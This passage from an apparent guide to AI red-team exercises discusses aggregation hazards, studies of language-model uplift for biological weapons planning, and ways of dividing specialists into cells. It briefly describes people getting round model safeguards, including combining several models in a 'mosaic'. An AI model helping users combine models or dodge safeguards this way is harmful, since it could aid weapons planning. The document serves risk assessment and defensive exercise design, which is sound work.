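The cells with models scored 0.22 points lower on average than those with the internet alone, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.64). No plan reached the satisfactory range. But with so few cells, the study could detect only differences of about one point or more, and Mouton and colleagues estimate that they would have needed ten times as many cells to confirm a difference of 0.22. They write that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". Much of that caution was lost in summary, and Walsh (2024), discussing the study's limitations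 in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes RAND as concluding flatly that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor.

The people in a cell seemed to matter more than its access to a model. The two cells with operational experience but little biology scored 1.25 and 2.12, the lowest and third-lowest of the fifteen. The cell of safeguard-breakers scored highest, at 5.24, though its members barely used that skill. They did well mainly because they read the academic literature carefully. Their score is probably too high, since only four experts assessed the plan and they skipped the joint discussion, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Even so, a group with no relevant background outscored cells that included biologists, so an organiser shouldn't assume that a group can't plan something in a field because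 none of its members has studied it.

A cell's work on biology also affected its operations planning. One cell scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology. It had based its operations on a misunderstanding of the biology, which left it with a viability score of 2.37. Another cell found a way around some of the harder biology and put the effort it saved into operations. It scored 5.11, the highest of the twelve main cells. RAND did not ask its members to write individual plans first, so what they could have planned alone is unknown.

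RAND handled sensitive material less strictly than Livermore did. Its researchers needed no clearances and used no classified information, but they worked on a protected network and reached the models only through a dedicated interface. The published report does not name the models, and it removes from the quoted prompts the methods that got past their safeguards. It does print excerpts from some troubling conversations, on the grounds that they generally mirror what is already online. That reasoning applies to each output separately, so it would also permit four public facts on a whiteboard, even if they were dangerous in combination. The viability score is less prone to this mistake because the experts judged complete plans.

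The finding about models is dated, since it concerns systems from 2023. In another RAND publication, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) held long dialogues with three models from 2024 and concluded that such models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. The two results are very different but could both be correct, because Brent and McKelvey judged the models' answers, whereas Mouton and colleagues compared what teams produced with and without a model.

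### Whether people in one room pool what they know

Psychologists have found that groups are bad at sharing relevant facts, but the worry about joint exercises depends on specialists doing so when they meet.

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reports a classic experiment in which small groups of students chose the best candidate for student president. When every member had read all the information, 83% of groups chose the strongest candidate. When the researchers divided the same information so that each member saw only part of it, fewer than a quarter did.

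Suppose three people are comparing candidates A and B. All of them know the same three points in B's favour and one in A's favour, and each also knows a different point for A that the others don't. Each person therefore starts out preferring B by three points to two. Together they know four points for A, so they should choose A, but they'll discover this only if each person mentions the point that only they know. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

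Facts that more people know are more likely to come up, partly because of simple probability. If each person who knows a fact has a chance p of mentioning it, a fact known to n people comes up with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.4, a fact that all three people in a group know has a 78% chance of coming up, while a fact only one knows has a 40% chance. People also favour facts that support what they already think. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, add that members may have more information than they can remember, and tend to recall whatever favours their first choice.

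*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined the results of 65 studies. Groups mentioned more of the facts that every member knew than of the facts that only one member knew, by about two standard deviations. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had full information.

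In the fictional exercise, items B, C, F and L each have only one holder. If each item has a 40% chance of coming up, independently of the others, the chance that all four come up looks reassuringly low, at 0.4⁴, or about one in forty.

But several features of a joint exercise raise that figure. The items aren't independent, because one remark prompts another. The biologist mentioned L only after somebody asked who sells S. The organiser has also told everyone to contribute from their own field, and if that raises each item's chance of coming up to 90%, all four come up about two times in three.

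The purpose of the meeting also matters. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (1992), Stasser and Stewart had groups of students discuss a murder mystery. They told some groups that the evidence was sufficient to solve the case and others that it was not, because earlier research suggested that people overlook less when they believe a correct answer exists. Looking for a route to harm, as red-teamers do, is more like solving a case than choosing whom to hire.

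The members of a red team may also know each other. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups of three a similar puzzle. Strangers did best when all the members had the same clues, but groups with at least two members who knew each other did best when the critical clues were divided. The familiar groups tended to pool their information, while strangers just added up their opinions. A standing red team that has worked together for a year is therefore more likely to complete a plan than the same specialists on their first morning together.

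A more basic reason not to treat poor pooling as a safeguard is that an aggregation hazard needs only one person to make the connection. Hidden-profile experiments record whether the group reaches the right decision, but in a joint exercise one quiet participant can work out the plan even if the group overlooks it.

### Connections between separate literatures

Committees fail to pool facts their members already know. A connection can also go unnoticed because the people who know one half never read about the other. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, gave the best-known example in *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986).

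Raynaud's syndrome is a disorder in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow too much in the cold. Swanson noticed that medical articles about it described changes in patients' blood, such as unusually high viscosity. Other articles reported that fish oil changed the same properties in the opposite direction. The two groups of researchers hardly ever cited each other, and nobody seemed to have suggested in print that fish oil might help. Swanson suggested it after reading both sets of articles. A small clinical trial published in 1989 found some benefit for patients who had Raynaud's without an underlying disease.

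Swanson reasoned that if one literature shows that X affects Y, and another shows that Y affects Z, then X may affect Z, even if no article mentions X and Z together. In the fictional plan, Y corresponds to the size of the firms that sell S, which is part of both what the biologist knows about suppliers and what the cybersecurity specialist knows about ordering systems.

Swanson's example and the committee experiments support opposite estimates, but they concern different obstacles. In Swanson's case, hardly anyone read both literatures. A joint exercise removes that obstacle by bringing together readers of each, but they still have to mention the right facts, which is the obstacle Stasser and Titus studied. An organiser who also removes the second obstacle, for example with a structured round of questions about where the fields meet, has done nearly everything possible to make a connection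 likely. That may be the purpose of the exercise, but the estimate should take the organiser's help into account.

Swanson's hypothesis had to be tested in a clinical trial, and most links that a reader finds between two literatures probably lead nowhere. A mixed group can screen links better than Swanson could, because each specialist can reject a bad one in seconds. This makes the group more useful to a developer, but it also makes the ideas the group keeps more dangerous.

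### A plan and the ability to carry it out

Physicists at Livermore could finish a bomb design on paper without building anything. Their report estimated that the plants needed to build the bomb would cost about $60 million, plus around $10 million a year to run with several hundred staff. Wellerstein also points out that the physicists had only designed a bomb, although headlines said they had built one. RAND likewise scored only plans, and Mouton and colleagues expected the laboratory work to be harder than the planning.

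Some of the gap is money and materials. The rest is what scholars call tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire through practice and from colleagues and that is hard to write down. When Frank introduced briefings on the Nth Country Experiment, he thought blueprints might convey some basic facts but understanding was much harder to transfer. He dismissed the popular belief that the secret of the bomb could pass to another country on a few sheets of paper. If he was right, a stolen exercise report is less dangerous than it looks.

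Brent and McKelvey think that safety assessments lean too heavily on the argument that dangerous projects require unwritten skill. They point to an extremist who taught himself enough difficult chemistry to make an explosive, and to past efforts to document laboratory procedures that supposedly depended on such skill. In their view, a model can describe in words most of what a determined person needs for a technical project.

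The best test so far is a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a real laboratory. The trial randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Each person worked alone, with no technical instruction, on five tasks that together modelled a sensitive virology procedure. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which participants had used a model.

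Only four of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks. The ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

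The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model chosen after seeing the results. They estimated that access to AI models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with access also got further through the procedures and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. So AI models of that generation probably helped novices a little, and a very large effect looks unlikely.

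The trial gives some support to both views of tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, as one would expect if people learn manual skills by watching. But 55% of the participants who had only the internet kept cells alive through several rounds of growth, a task that experts had expected to be hard for anyone without a mentor. The need for tacit knowledge seems to be a much bigger barrier at some steps than at others, and experts aren't especially good at predicting which ones.

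Anthropic's statement about a newer model sounds much more alarming. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

The two results don't contradict each other. Hong and colleagues studied lone novices using models from mid-2025. Anthropic was describing a model released about a year later, and organisations that already have money and skilled staff. Such organisations can recognise a wrong answer, ask a better question and hire someone with the necessary manual skill. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures to estimate the worst case. However, Anthropic's statement is a company's judgement of its own product, and a randomised trial is stronger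 evidence for the people and models it covers.

A joint exercise falls between the two cases. Its participants are experts, so they can produce a better plan than any novice could, but whoever steals or misuses the plan may lack skills that the experts took for granted. The evidence is also all about biology. A lack of skill is probably less of an obstacle to carrying out a plan that runs mostly on computers, because a working program can be copied, unlike manual skill.

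### The model as a connector of fields

Besides giving the group information, the model could make the connection itself. Its training data includes text about the trade in S, the ordering systems of mid-sized firms and the review of payments, so none of the four items is private to one member in the way that Stasser and Titus describe. There is also no gap between people who read separate literatures, as there was in Swanson's case. The only remaining obstacle may be that somebody has to ask the model the right question.

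The evidence on whether a mixed group could assemble a dangerous plan is indirect. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology questions that they could answer at a computer. Participants with access to several models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. This comparison may overstate the novices' advantage, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't use a model.

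These models were mostly of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, so progress in AI over those months explains little of the contrast between a fourfold gain and hardly any gain. At least part of the contrast comes from the difference between answering questions and doing laboratory work, and writing a plan, as a red team does, is much more like answering questions.

Models working alone often did better than novices using them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people weren't getting the models to perform as well as they could. If the same is true of planning, a group's failure to make a connection is weak evidence that the model couldn't have made it. An organiser should therefore estimate the model's chance of assembling a dangerous plan separately, instead of slightly raising the estimate for the group.

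Zhang and colleagues also criticise studies that test one model at a time, because "adversaries might exploit combinations of LLMs in a mosaic" to assemble capabilities or get round any single model's safeguards. An attacker could ask one model about suppliers and another about payments, and neither would receive the whole plan. Almost 90% of their participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

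Models are also starting to operate specialist software. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that AI agents could carry out initial interactions with biological tools, which might reduce the expertise a user needs. In a joint exercise, a group without a particular specialist could therefore get part of that specialist's contribution from an agent.

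These studies asked only about biology, and none had a model link it with computer systems and payments. Success on their questions doesn't prove that a model can pick out the one useful link among thousands of useless ones. Sceptics can reasonably argue that a model that proposes a hundred plausible connections still needs someone who can tell which are real, and Hong and colleagues found that models often gave novices wrong genetic sequences and reagents. A joint exercise, however, already includes specialists who can tell. A model and specialists who check its proposals may well be more capable together than either alone, but nobody seems to have published a test of this across fields.

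An organiser could first run a small test using a harmless puzzle that needs one fact from each field. Each specialist would try it alone, then the group would try it without the model and again with it. The organiser would also test the model by itself. This isn't documented AI practice, and one puzzle would prove little, but it would at least show whether the model connects the facts without help, which is the assumption that changes the estimate most.

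### What should raise or lower the estimate

It helps to estimate separately the chance that somebody leaves the exercise with a dangerous plan and the chance that a person who obtained the plan could carry it out. A combined estimate can look reassuringly low because that person would probably lack the laboratory skill, even when the exercise is almost certain to produce a plan.

The organiser can start the first estimate with a rough calculation. Suppose each of the four items has an 80% chance of coming up, and if all four do, there is a 50% chance that someone connects them. The chance of both is 0.8⁴ × 0.5, or about 20%. If a model in the session raises the chance of a connection to 80%, the result is about 33%. The inputs are guesses and the items aren't really independent, so the result is a guess too. But to use the calculation, the organiser has to identify which input most affects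 the result, and a colleague can then dispute it.

The estimate should go up when:

- the scenario tells participants that a route exists, or asks them directly where their fields meet;
- the specialists already know each other, or have weeks to work and can read between sessions;
- one person understands two of the fields well enough to see a link without being told;
- participants can check a proposed link on the spot, by asking a colleague or searching public sources;
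- everyone uses the same model session (control of its records is a separate problem).

The estimate should go down when a necessary item isn't public, nobody in the room knows it, and the model can't supply it. It should also go down when the group can't tell a good plan from a bad one, as with the Livermore physicists, who could not test their design. The absence of a specialist should lower it only slightly, given how well RAND's safeguard-breakers did by reading. A short meeting between strangers should lower it more, unless the organiser plans to ask each of them for everything relevant.

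The second estimate depends on who might get hold of the plan. If the plan includes steps that require laboratory practice, the estimate should be substantially lower for an untrained person working alone, at least with models like those of mid-2025. It should be only slightly lower for a well-funded group, which can hire people who already have that practice.

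## Dividing information and specialists among separate cells

An organiser who expects a mixed group to assemble a dangerous plan can try to prevent this by dividing participants into cells, which are groups that work separately from each other. This requires a partition, a division of people and items of information among the cells so that no cell holds a complete hazardous combination.

No AI developer appears to have published a procedure for this. RAND's planning cells worked separately, but RAND wanted most of them to have a full range of skills, which is the opposite of a partition. The procedure here borrows from database security and from the rules that stop financial analysts from advising competing clients. In order, the control group:

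1. lists the items that the exercise may bring together;
2. identifies the hazardous combinations among them;
3. assigns items and people to cells;
4. checks what each person already knows;
5. approves whatever passes between cells.

Staff should expect to go back a step or two, because what a participant already knows can make an assignment unsuitable even if it seemed sound when planned.

### Listing the items and finding the combinations

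Suppose an exercise involves nine harmless facts, three each from biology, cybersecurity and finance. There are 27 cross-field pairs to review, nine for each combination of two fields. There are also 81 sets of three that span more than one field, because only three of the 84 possible sets come from a single field.

For each set, a reviewer asks whether it reveals something dangerous that no smaller part of it reveals. Suppose the review finds four hazardous combinations:

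- {B1, C1, F1}
- {B2, C2}
- {B2, C1, F3}
- {C3, F2}

Reviewing the pairs first saves work. Once {B2, C2} and {C3, F2} are on the list, the seven triples that contain each pair need no separate review, which removes 14 of the 81.

The review stops at triples only for convenience, and it would have missed the plan on the whiteboard, which needed four items. Nine items form 126 sets of four, which a patient reviewer could still get through, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten items from each field would form 300 cross-field pairs and 3,700 cross-field triples. Staff with a list that long will have to concentrate on the items that seem most relevant to the scenario and accept that they may overlook something.

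This method finds dangerous links between items but doesn't help when the danger comes from the number of items. The US government's National Computer Security Center (NCSC) called the first problem "data association" and the second "cardinal aggregation". Staff can limit how many items each cell receives, but if any 23 of 500 similar items are secret when combined, the exercise would need 23 cells with at most 22 items each, which few organisers could fill. Audit, which NCSC lists among its techniques, is more practical because staff can keep a running count of what each person has seen.

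### Who can draw up the list

Whoever writes the list of hazardous combinations sees every plan that the partition is supposed to prevent. Software doesn't remove this problem, because somebody must first tell the algorithm to keep B2 away from C2. *Data protection by means of fragmentation in various different distributed storage systems* (2017), a survey of methods for splitting up databases, found that all the fragmentation algorithms it covered needed a person to define how confidential the data was.

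If one person wrote the list, as few people as possible would know all of it, but that person would probably miss links to unfamiliar fields. A good list therefore takes knowledge of several fields, and the people who write it are in effect holding a small joint exercise. They should already have permission to know a complete plan.

Two or three members of the control group are probably enough to write the list of nine items. They can't join a cell afterwards, because they would already know all four combinations. But one of them could sensibly serve as the integrator, the person authorised to see the cells' results together, since they already know most of what that role reveals.

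Outside specialists can help without seeing the whole set of items. Each describes what the items from their own field do, for example "C2 removes a manual check", and the authors match these descriptions across fields. This method can miss items that don't seem to do anything. A biologist asked for useful facts about process P would probably not have thought to include item L, the size of the firms that sell S.

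A more basic difficulty is that staff can separate only the combinations someone has foreseen, while a joint exercise is meant to find new ones. A partition therefore protects better in areas the developer already understands than in those where the exercise has most to discover.

### Assigning the items to cells

The assignment has a simple mathematical form. Items are points, hazardous combinations are sets of points, and an assignment is valid if

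h ⊈ P for every hazardous combination h and every cell P.

In words, each cell must lack at least one item from every hazardous combination.

Mathematicians call this hypergraph colouring. In ordinary graph colouring, each point gets a colour, and no two points joined by a line may share one. A hypergraph replaces the lines with sets that can contain more than two points, and no set may be all one colour. Here each colour is a cell. B2 and C2 must be in different cells, but two of B1, C1 and F1 may share a cell if the third is in another.

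*Fragmentation and Encryption to Enforce Privacy in Data Storage* (Ciriani, De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues, 2007) applied this idea to databases. It defines a confidentiality constraint as a set of attributes, or columns of a table, that nobody should see together. In its example, a hospital has a table of patients' names, dates of birth, ZIP codes, illnesses and physicians. Neither the list of names nor the list of illnesses is secret, but the hospital must not reveal who has which illness. A date of birth and a ZIP code can together identify someone, so the constraints also forbid showing both alongside illnesses. The solution splits the table into three fragments: names, dates of birth with ZIP codes, and illnesses with physicians.

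Each fragment of the table corresponds to a cell, and each constraint corresponds to a hazardous combination of items. Ciriani and colleagues don't allow one constraint to contain another, which matches the rule that every item in a hazardous combination must be necessary. Splitting the table doesn't protect an attribute that is sensitive by itself, such as a social security number, so they encrypt it. Exercise staff would leave out such an item or replace it with a surrogate, a harmless stand-in of similar difficulty.

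Finding the smallest possible number of fragments is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Ciriani and colleagues therefore offer a shortcut that gives a valid answer but not always the best one:

1. Choose the attribute that appears in the most unresolved constraints.
2. Mark those constraints as resolved.
3. Put the attribute in the first fragment where it doesn't complete any constraint, or start a new fragment if there is none.
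4. Repeat until every attribute has a place. Once no unresolved constraints remain, take the rest in any order.

Among the nine items, B2 and C1 tie for first place because each appears in two hazardous combinations. If staff settle every tie alphabetically, they get the cells {B1, B2, B3, C1, C3} and {C2, F1, F2, F3}. This division is valid, but it keeps together only nine of the 25 permitted cross-field pairs (27 pairs minus the two hazardous ones).

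A better division is {B1, B2, C1, F2} and {B3, C2, C3, F1, F3}. The first cell lacks F1, C2, F3 and C3, and the second lacks B1, B2 and F2, so each is missing at least one item from every hazardous combination. The first cell keeps five permitted pairs and the second keeps eight, for a total of 13, while separation by field keeps none.

The shortcut can do even better if staff take C1 first, then C2 and F2, then the remaining items alphabetically. This produces {B1, B3, C1, C2, F2, F3} and {B2, C3, F1}, which keep 15 pairs. No division that gives each item to only one cell can keep more. Every cell must lack at least one item from each of {B1, C1, F1}, {B2, C2} and {C3, F2}. These sets share no items, so a cell must lack at least three items and can hold at most six. Six items form at most 12 cross-field pairs, and the other three form at most three more.

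Ciriani and colleagues call a division "minimal" if merging any two fragments would violate a constraint. All three of these divisions are minimal, but one keeps 15 pairs and another keeps nine, so a minimal division is not necessarily a good one. With nine items there are only 255 ways to fill two cells, and a short program can try them all.

Counting pairs also treats every pair as equally useful. Ciriani, De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues later also considered the "affinity" of attributes within a fragment, in *Combining fragmentation and encryption to protect privacy in data storage*. In *Fragmentation in presence of data dependencies*, De Capitani di Vimercati, Foresti and colleagues added "visibility constraints", which specify attributes that must appear together in some fragment. An organiser who mainly wants to know what happens when C1 and F3 are combined should require that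 pair before counting the others.

The guarantee that these methods give a hospital doesn't carry over to an exercise. Somebody who steals all three hospital fragments still can't tell which illness belongs to which name, because nothing readable links the rows. The items in an exercise are general facts that can be combined without any such link, so anyone who obtains both cells' notes has all nine items and all four hazardous combinations. Ciriani and colleagues criticise an earlier design that divided data between two servers and assumed that the servers would never communicate. They call that assumption "clearly too strong", because collusion between the servers or their users would easily defeat it. Dividing specialists among cells depends on the same assumption, but people in different cells meet informally, for example at lunch.

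### Checking what people already know

*Secure Databases* (1979) defines a database as compromised when the set of things a user knows overlaps with the set of things that user must not know. The known set can include facts that aren't in the database at all. The equivalent rule for an exercise is

h ⊈ K(P) for every hazardous combination h and every cell P,

where K(P) is everything that the members of cell P have received, already know or can work out.

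This makes a large difference to the nine-item example. Suppose all nine items are basic facts, so that every biologist knows B1 to B3 and every cybersecurity specialist knows C1 to C3. If the first cell includes one of each, it has both parts of {B2, C2} from the start, even though staff assigned C2 to the other cell. The division that keeps 13 pairs and the one that keeps 15 both fail in this case.

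All four hazardous combinations include an item from cybersecurity, so the biologist and the finance specialist can still safely work together while the cybersecurity specialist works alone. This keeps nine pairs of items, each combining biology with finance. Staff can mix items more finely only if they hand them out themselves, for example as details of a fictional company, or if the specialists are so narrow that one knows C1 and another knows C2.

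Finding out what people know is awkward, because asking "Do you know C2?" reveals that C2 matters. Staff can instead ask about previous jobs, earlier exercises and broad topics, including some topics unrelated to the scenario.

The AI model needs the same check, because it has probably learned every public item. Someone who holds B2 can ask the model an innocent question and get C2 in reply, so a partition also needs limits on model sessions.

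### The Chinese Wall rule

A person's knowledge changes during an exercise, and the most useful rule for handling this comes from finance. Brewer and Nash formalised it in 1989 in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, using the example of a market analyst who sees the confidential plans of client companies. The analyst may advise a bank and an oil company, but not two competing oil companies.

Brewer and Nash group competing companies into "conflict of interest classes" and let each analyst see the files of at most one company in each class. A new analyst may open any file, but that choice limits what they can open later. For example, an analyst who opens Oil Company-A's file can still open Bank-A's, but not Oil Company-B's.

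Military systems usually work differently. The Bell-LaPadula model, which Brewer and Nash use for comparison, gives each person a clearance level and a list of need-to-know categories, which limit them to the information their task requires, whatever their clearance. Brewer and Nash ask what happens when one analyst falls ill and another has to take over a file. The clearance level and categories don't show whether the replacement has already opened a competitor's file, so the system also needs a table of who has seen what, with a row for each person and a column for each file.

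An exercise needs a similar record that also covers earlier exercises. Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* describes how Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, gained access to many compartments through seniority, long service and his work in counterintelligence, which let him betray almost the entire US agent network in Russia. A red-teamer who joins a different cell every few months could accumulate hazardous combinations of information in the same way, even if each exercise had a valid partition.

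Before staff can use the rule, it must cover hazardous combinations of more than two items. Brewer and Nash's conflicts are between two companies. *Chinese Wall Security Policy Model*, a later chapter, reports a major flaw in their original proof but also defines conflict of interest as a relation between two datasets. These definitions cover {B2, C2} but not {B1, C1, F1}, in which any two items are harmless together. Staff should refuse a request if the new item, together with everything the recipients already know, would complete a hazardous combination.

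### Approving what passes between cells

Suppose staff hand out the items and use the two cells that keep 13 pairs. The first cell, {B1, B2, C1, F2}, may receive only B3, because each of the other four items would complete a hazardous combination. The second, {B3, C2, C3, F1, F3}, may receive either B1 or C1, but not both, because it already has F1. If staff send B3 to the first cell and B1 to the second, the number of permitted pairs rises from 13 to 19.

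Ciriani and colleagues forbid two fragments of a database from sharing an attribute, because someone could use it to match up the rows. Sharing an item between two cells in an exercise is less harmful, but it does give their members something to talk about.

Brewer and Nash also noticed that information can leak indirectly. One analyst might copy a fact from Oil Company-A's file into Bank-A's, where a second analyst, who works for Oil Company-B and the same bank, could read it. Their rule therefore forbids anyone who can read undisguised information about one company from writing in another company's file. Read literally, the rule stops an analyst who works for a bank and an oil company from writing in either file. Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, criticised the model as too restrictive in practice. Exercise staff can get much of the benefit by sending every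 message in writing through the control group, as the Livermore laboratory did with its physicists' questions.

The control group can sometimes send a message that reveals less than the information behind it. If a cell needs to know whether its plan could finish in time, the control group can answer "yes, within a week" without explaining why. Brewer and Nash let disguised information circulate freely, but they warn that a disguise works only if there is enough data to prevent anyone from tracing it to its source. They assume this is possible and don't address the problem of inference. Hiding the source is much harder in an exercise with three specialists than in a bank with hundreds of clients.

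Refusals can also leak information, as the denials in *Halkin* would have. If the control group refuses only dangerous requests, a cell that holds B2 and asks for C2 learns from the refusal that the combination is dangerous. One solution is for the control group to decide before the exercise which items it will pass and when, and to refuse everything else, whether or not it is dangerous. This frustrates participants, who will sometimes be refused a harmless fact they need, but they can't learn anything from the pattern of answers.

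### Choosing an arrangement

Instead of using mixed cells, the organiser could separate the specialists by field, run several sessions with different people, or authorise everyone to know a complete plan and then put them in one room.

Staff can change the division for each session. The first session might use {B2, C1, F2} and {B1, B3, C2, C3, F1, F3}, and the second {B2, C3, F1} and {B1, B3, C1, C2, F2, F3}. Each division keeps 15 pairs, and together they cover 23 of the 25. Only B2 with F3 and C1 with F1 are missing, and a third session could add both. Each session also needs different people, because anyone who attended the smaller cell in both sessions would know F2 from the first and C3 from the second, which is a hazardous combination.

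The table assumes that staff hand out the items and that every mixed cell has one specialist from each field.

| Arrangement | Permitted pairs kept (of 25) | Specialists needed | Better choice when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation by field | 0 | 3 | the combinations are unknown and nobody may learn a complete plan |
| Two mixed cells | 13, or 15 at best | 6 | the hazardous combinations are few and well understood |
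| Two sessions with different people | 23 | 12 | coverage matters and there are plenty of specialists |
| One room | 25, plus every hazardous combination | 3 | the combinations are unknown but the participants may know a complete plan |

Separation by field is the only divided arrangement that doesn't depend on a list of cross-field combinations. It protects against combinations that nobody thought of, as long as each specialist knows only one field. It also suits a developer who mainly wants to know what the model can do within each field. An integrator can compare the results afterwards, but then one person has to find the connections that a group might have found.

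Mixed cells take the most preparation per specialist, and how well they work depends on how good the list of dangerous combinations is. They suit a repeat exercise, in which the developer already knows which combinations are dangerous and wants to see whether a new model handles the permitted ones differently.

Successive sessions let staff correct the list between rounds, which helps when they aren't sure of it. But twelve specialists are hard to find, and most of them probably know each other from conferences. Brewer and Nash describe a similar shortage. They prove that a firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest conflict class, but note that even this may not be enough. If five analysts advise five different car companies but all choose Oil Company-A, nobody may look at Oil Company-B. An organiser should therefore keep one specialist from each field out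 of the early sessions.

The argument for keeping everyone in one room is that dividing people also creates problems. According to *Security Engineering*, some intelligence agencies have over a million active compartments, and managing them is a significant problem. Other agencies give people with high clearances relatively wide access, which can be disastrous when controls fail, as they did with Ames. But an exercise is much smaller than an agency. Three authorised people who know the whole plan may well be easier to protect than twelve who each know part of it and the staff who carry messages between them.

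If the organiser can find participants it would trust with the finished plan, one room looks better than mixed cells for a first exercise on a poorly understood scenario, because mixed cells would rely on a list that is mostly guesswork. If it can't, separating participants by field is safer. This comparison doesn't account for how much each arrangement distorts the measured results.

### How a partition fails

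Most failures first show up when a cell uses an item that nobody sent it. Staff will notice this only if they compare the cell's notes with a record of what it has received. They then need to trace the item's source, because the remedy depends on the cause.

The source may be a specialist who knows two fields. A biologist who once ran a laboratory's ordering system may know C2 as well as any cybersecurity specialist. The sign is that someone supplies an item from outside their declared field, or corrects a colleague from another profession, and can explain how they knew. Colleagues who heard the item will still know it after that person moves to another cell, so staff have to add it to the record for everyone who was present and check the hazardous combinations again.

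When separate cells talk informally, one may start to use the other's wording, or ask a question that makes sense only to someone who has heard the other half of the scenario. Staff can make this easier to spot by giving any item that both cells hold a different name in each. For example, if B3 is "the lamp" in the first cell and "the gate" in the second, a mention of the gate in the first cell shows that the two have been talking.

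Sometimes nobody has leaked anything and the cell has worked the item out. De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues studied this problem in databases, where earlier methods had assumed that attributes were independent. A hospital might hide patients' illnesses but publish their treatments, and a reader who sees that a patient has a leg cast can guess the rest. They describe three ways in which such a dependency breaks a division:

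- The attributes in one fragment reveal a missing attribute, which completes a forbidden combination there.
- The attributes in one fragment reveal an attribute that appears in another, so a reader can match the two fragments.
- Two fragments each reveal the same missing attribute, which also lets a reader match them.

The first way of breaking a division can happen within a single cell. Suppose anyone who knows F3 can work out F2. The cell {B3, C2, C3, F1, F3} then has both C3 and F2, although staff never gave it F2. When this happens, the missing item appears in the cell's notes as a conclusion, often after "so" or "which must mean". The other two are mainly a danger once somebody obtains notes from both cells and tries to fit them together.

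To repair the list, staff replace the inferred item with whatever reveals it. Since F3 reveals F2, the combination {C3, F2} produces a new one, {C3, F3}. The division that kept 13 pairs is no longer valid, but the division into {B2, C3, F1} and {B1, B3, C1, C2, F2, F3} still works. Inferences can form chains, so staff have to repeat the replacement until it produces no new combinations. In the hospital example, a treatment reveals an illness, and the illness may reveal the patient's job, as silicosis does for a miner.

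An unlisted combination is the hardest failure to notice, because every item is where it should be and the record of messages is in order. The signs are that a cell produces a plan more serious than its items should allow, or that a participant stops and asks whether to write something down. Staff should then apply the written test to the plan and add any new hazardous combination to the list. They also have to recheck the other cells, since one may already hold the same items without having seen the connection.

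## Controlling access, records and stopping points during the exercise

A partition fails when people or records move from one cell to another. During play, participants can carry an item across by talking, taking notes or typing into an AI model. Staff therefore need rules about who may see what, control over the records, and a way to stop play when an item turns up in the wrong cell.

### Clearance, need-to-know and compartments

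Clearance, need-to-know and compartmentalisation are separate controls, though people often treat them as one because organisations that use one tend to use all three. Clearance is a judgement that a person can be trusted with a certain level of secrets. Need-to-know is a decision that a person's task requires a particular piece of information. Compartmentalisation keeps information in separate rooms, accounts and files, so that even a trusted person with a good reason has to go through someone else to reach it.

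Under Obama's executive order, a person can access classified information only with a favourable eligibility decision, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. Agencies also have to establish the need before they start the clearance procedure. An organiser who follows that sequence will define the roles first and vet only the people likely to fill them, which also limits how many outsiders learn that the exercise exists.

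A dishonest person can pass vetting, a busy manager can approve every request because the information might be useful, and information leaks between compartments when two cells share a printer. Even when all three controls work, staff have to check each request against the list of hazardous combinations, because a biologist who holds B2 may have clearance for C2 and a genuine need for it.

### What developers and government institutes document

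Ahmad and colleagues name three remedies for the information hazards of red-teaming: control of information, strict access protocols and responsible disclosure. They don't say there what an access protocol should contain, but they say more about which version of a model testers should use. Testers can use an early version without safeguards to learn what the model can do, or a finished one to see what the public will encounter. The early version carries more aggregation hazard because it may answer a question that links two fields when the finished version would refuse.

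The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes its access controls in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before it took its current name in February 2025. Staff work in several groups with access based on their role, and each group has a named list of members and works on a need-to-know basis. The institute uses one code name for each main AI company and another for each pre-deployment test, to protect information beyond the testing team. This is probably the closest documented practice to the cells of a joint exercise, but dividing staff by role doesn't show them which items would be dangerous together.

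The US equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May, NIST (2026) announced that CAISI's agreements with developers support testing in classified environments. Developers frequently supply models with reduced or no safeguards, and evaluators from across government may take part. Specialists from several agencies working on such a model would be in much the same position as participants in a joint exercise, although a classified environment also imposes clearance and need-to-know requirements.

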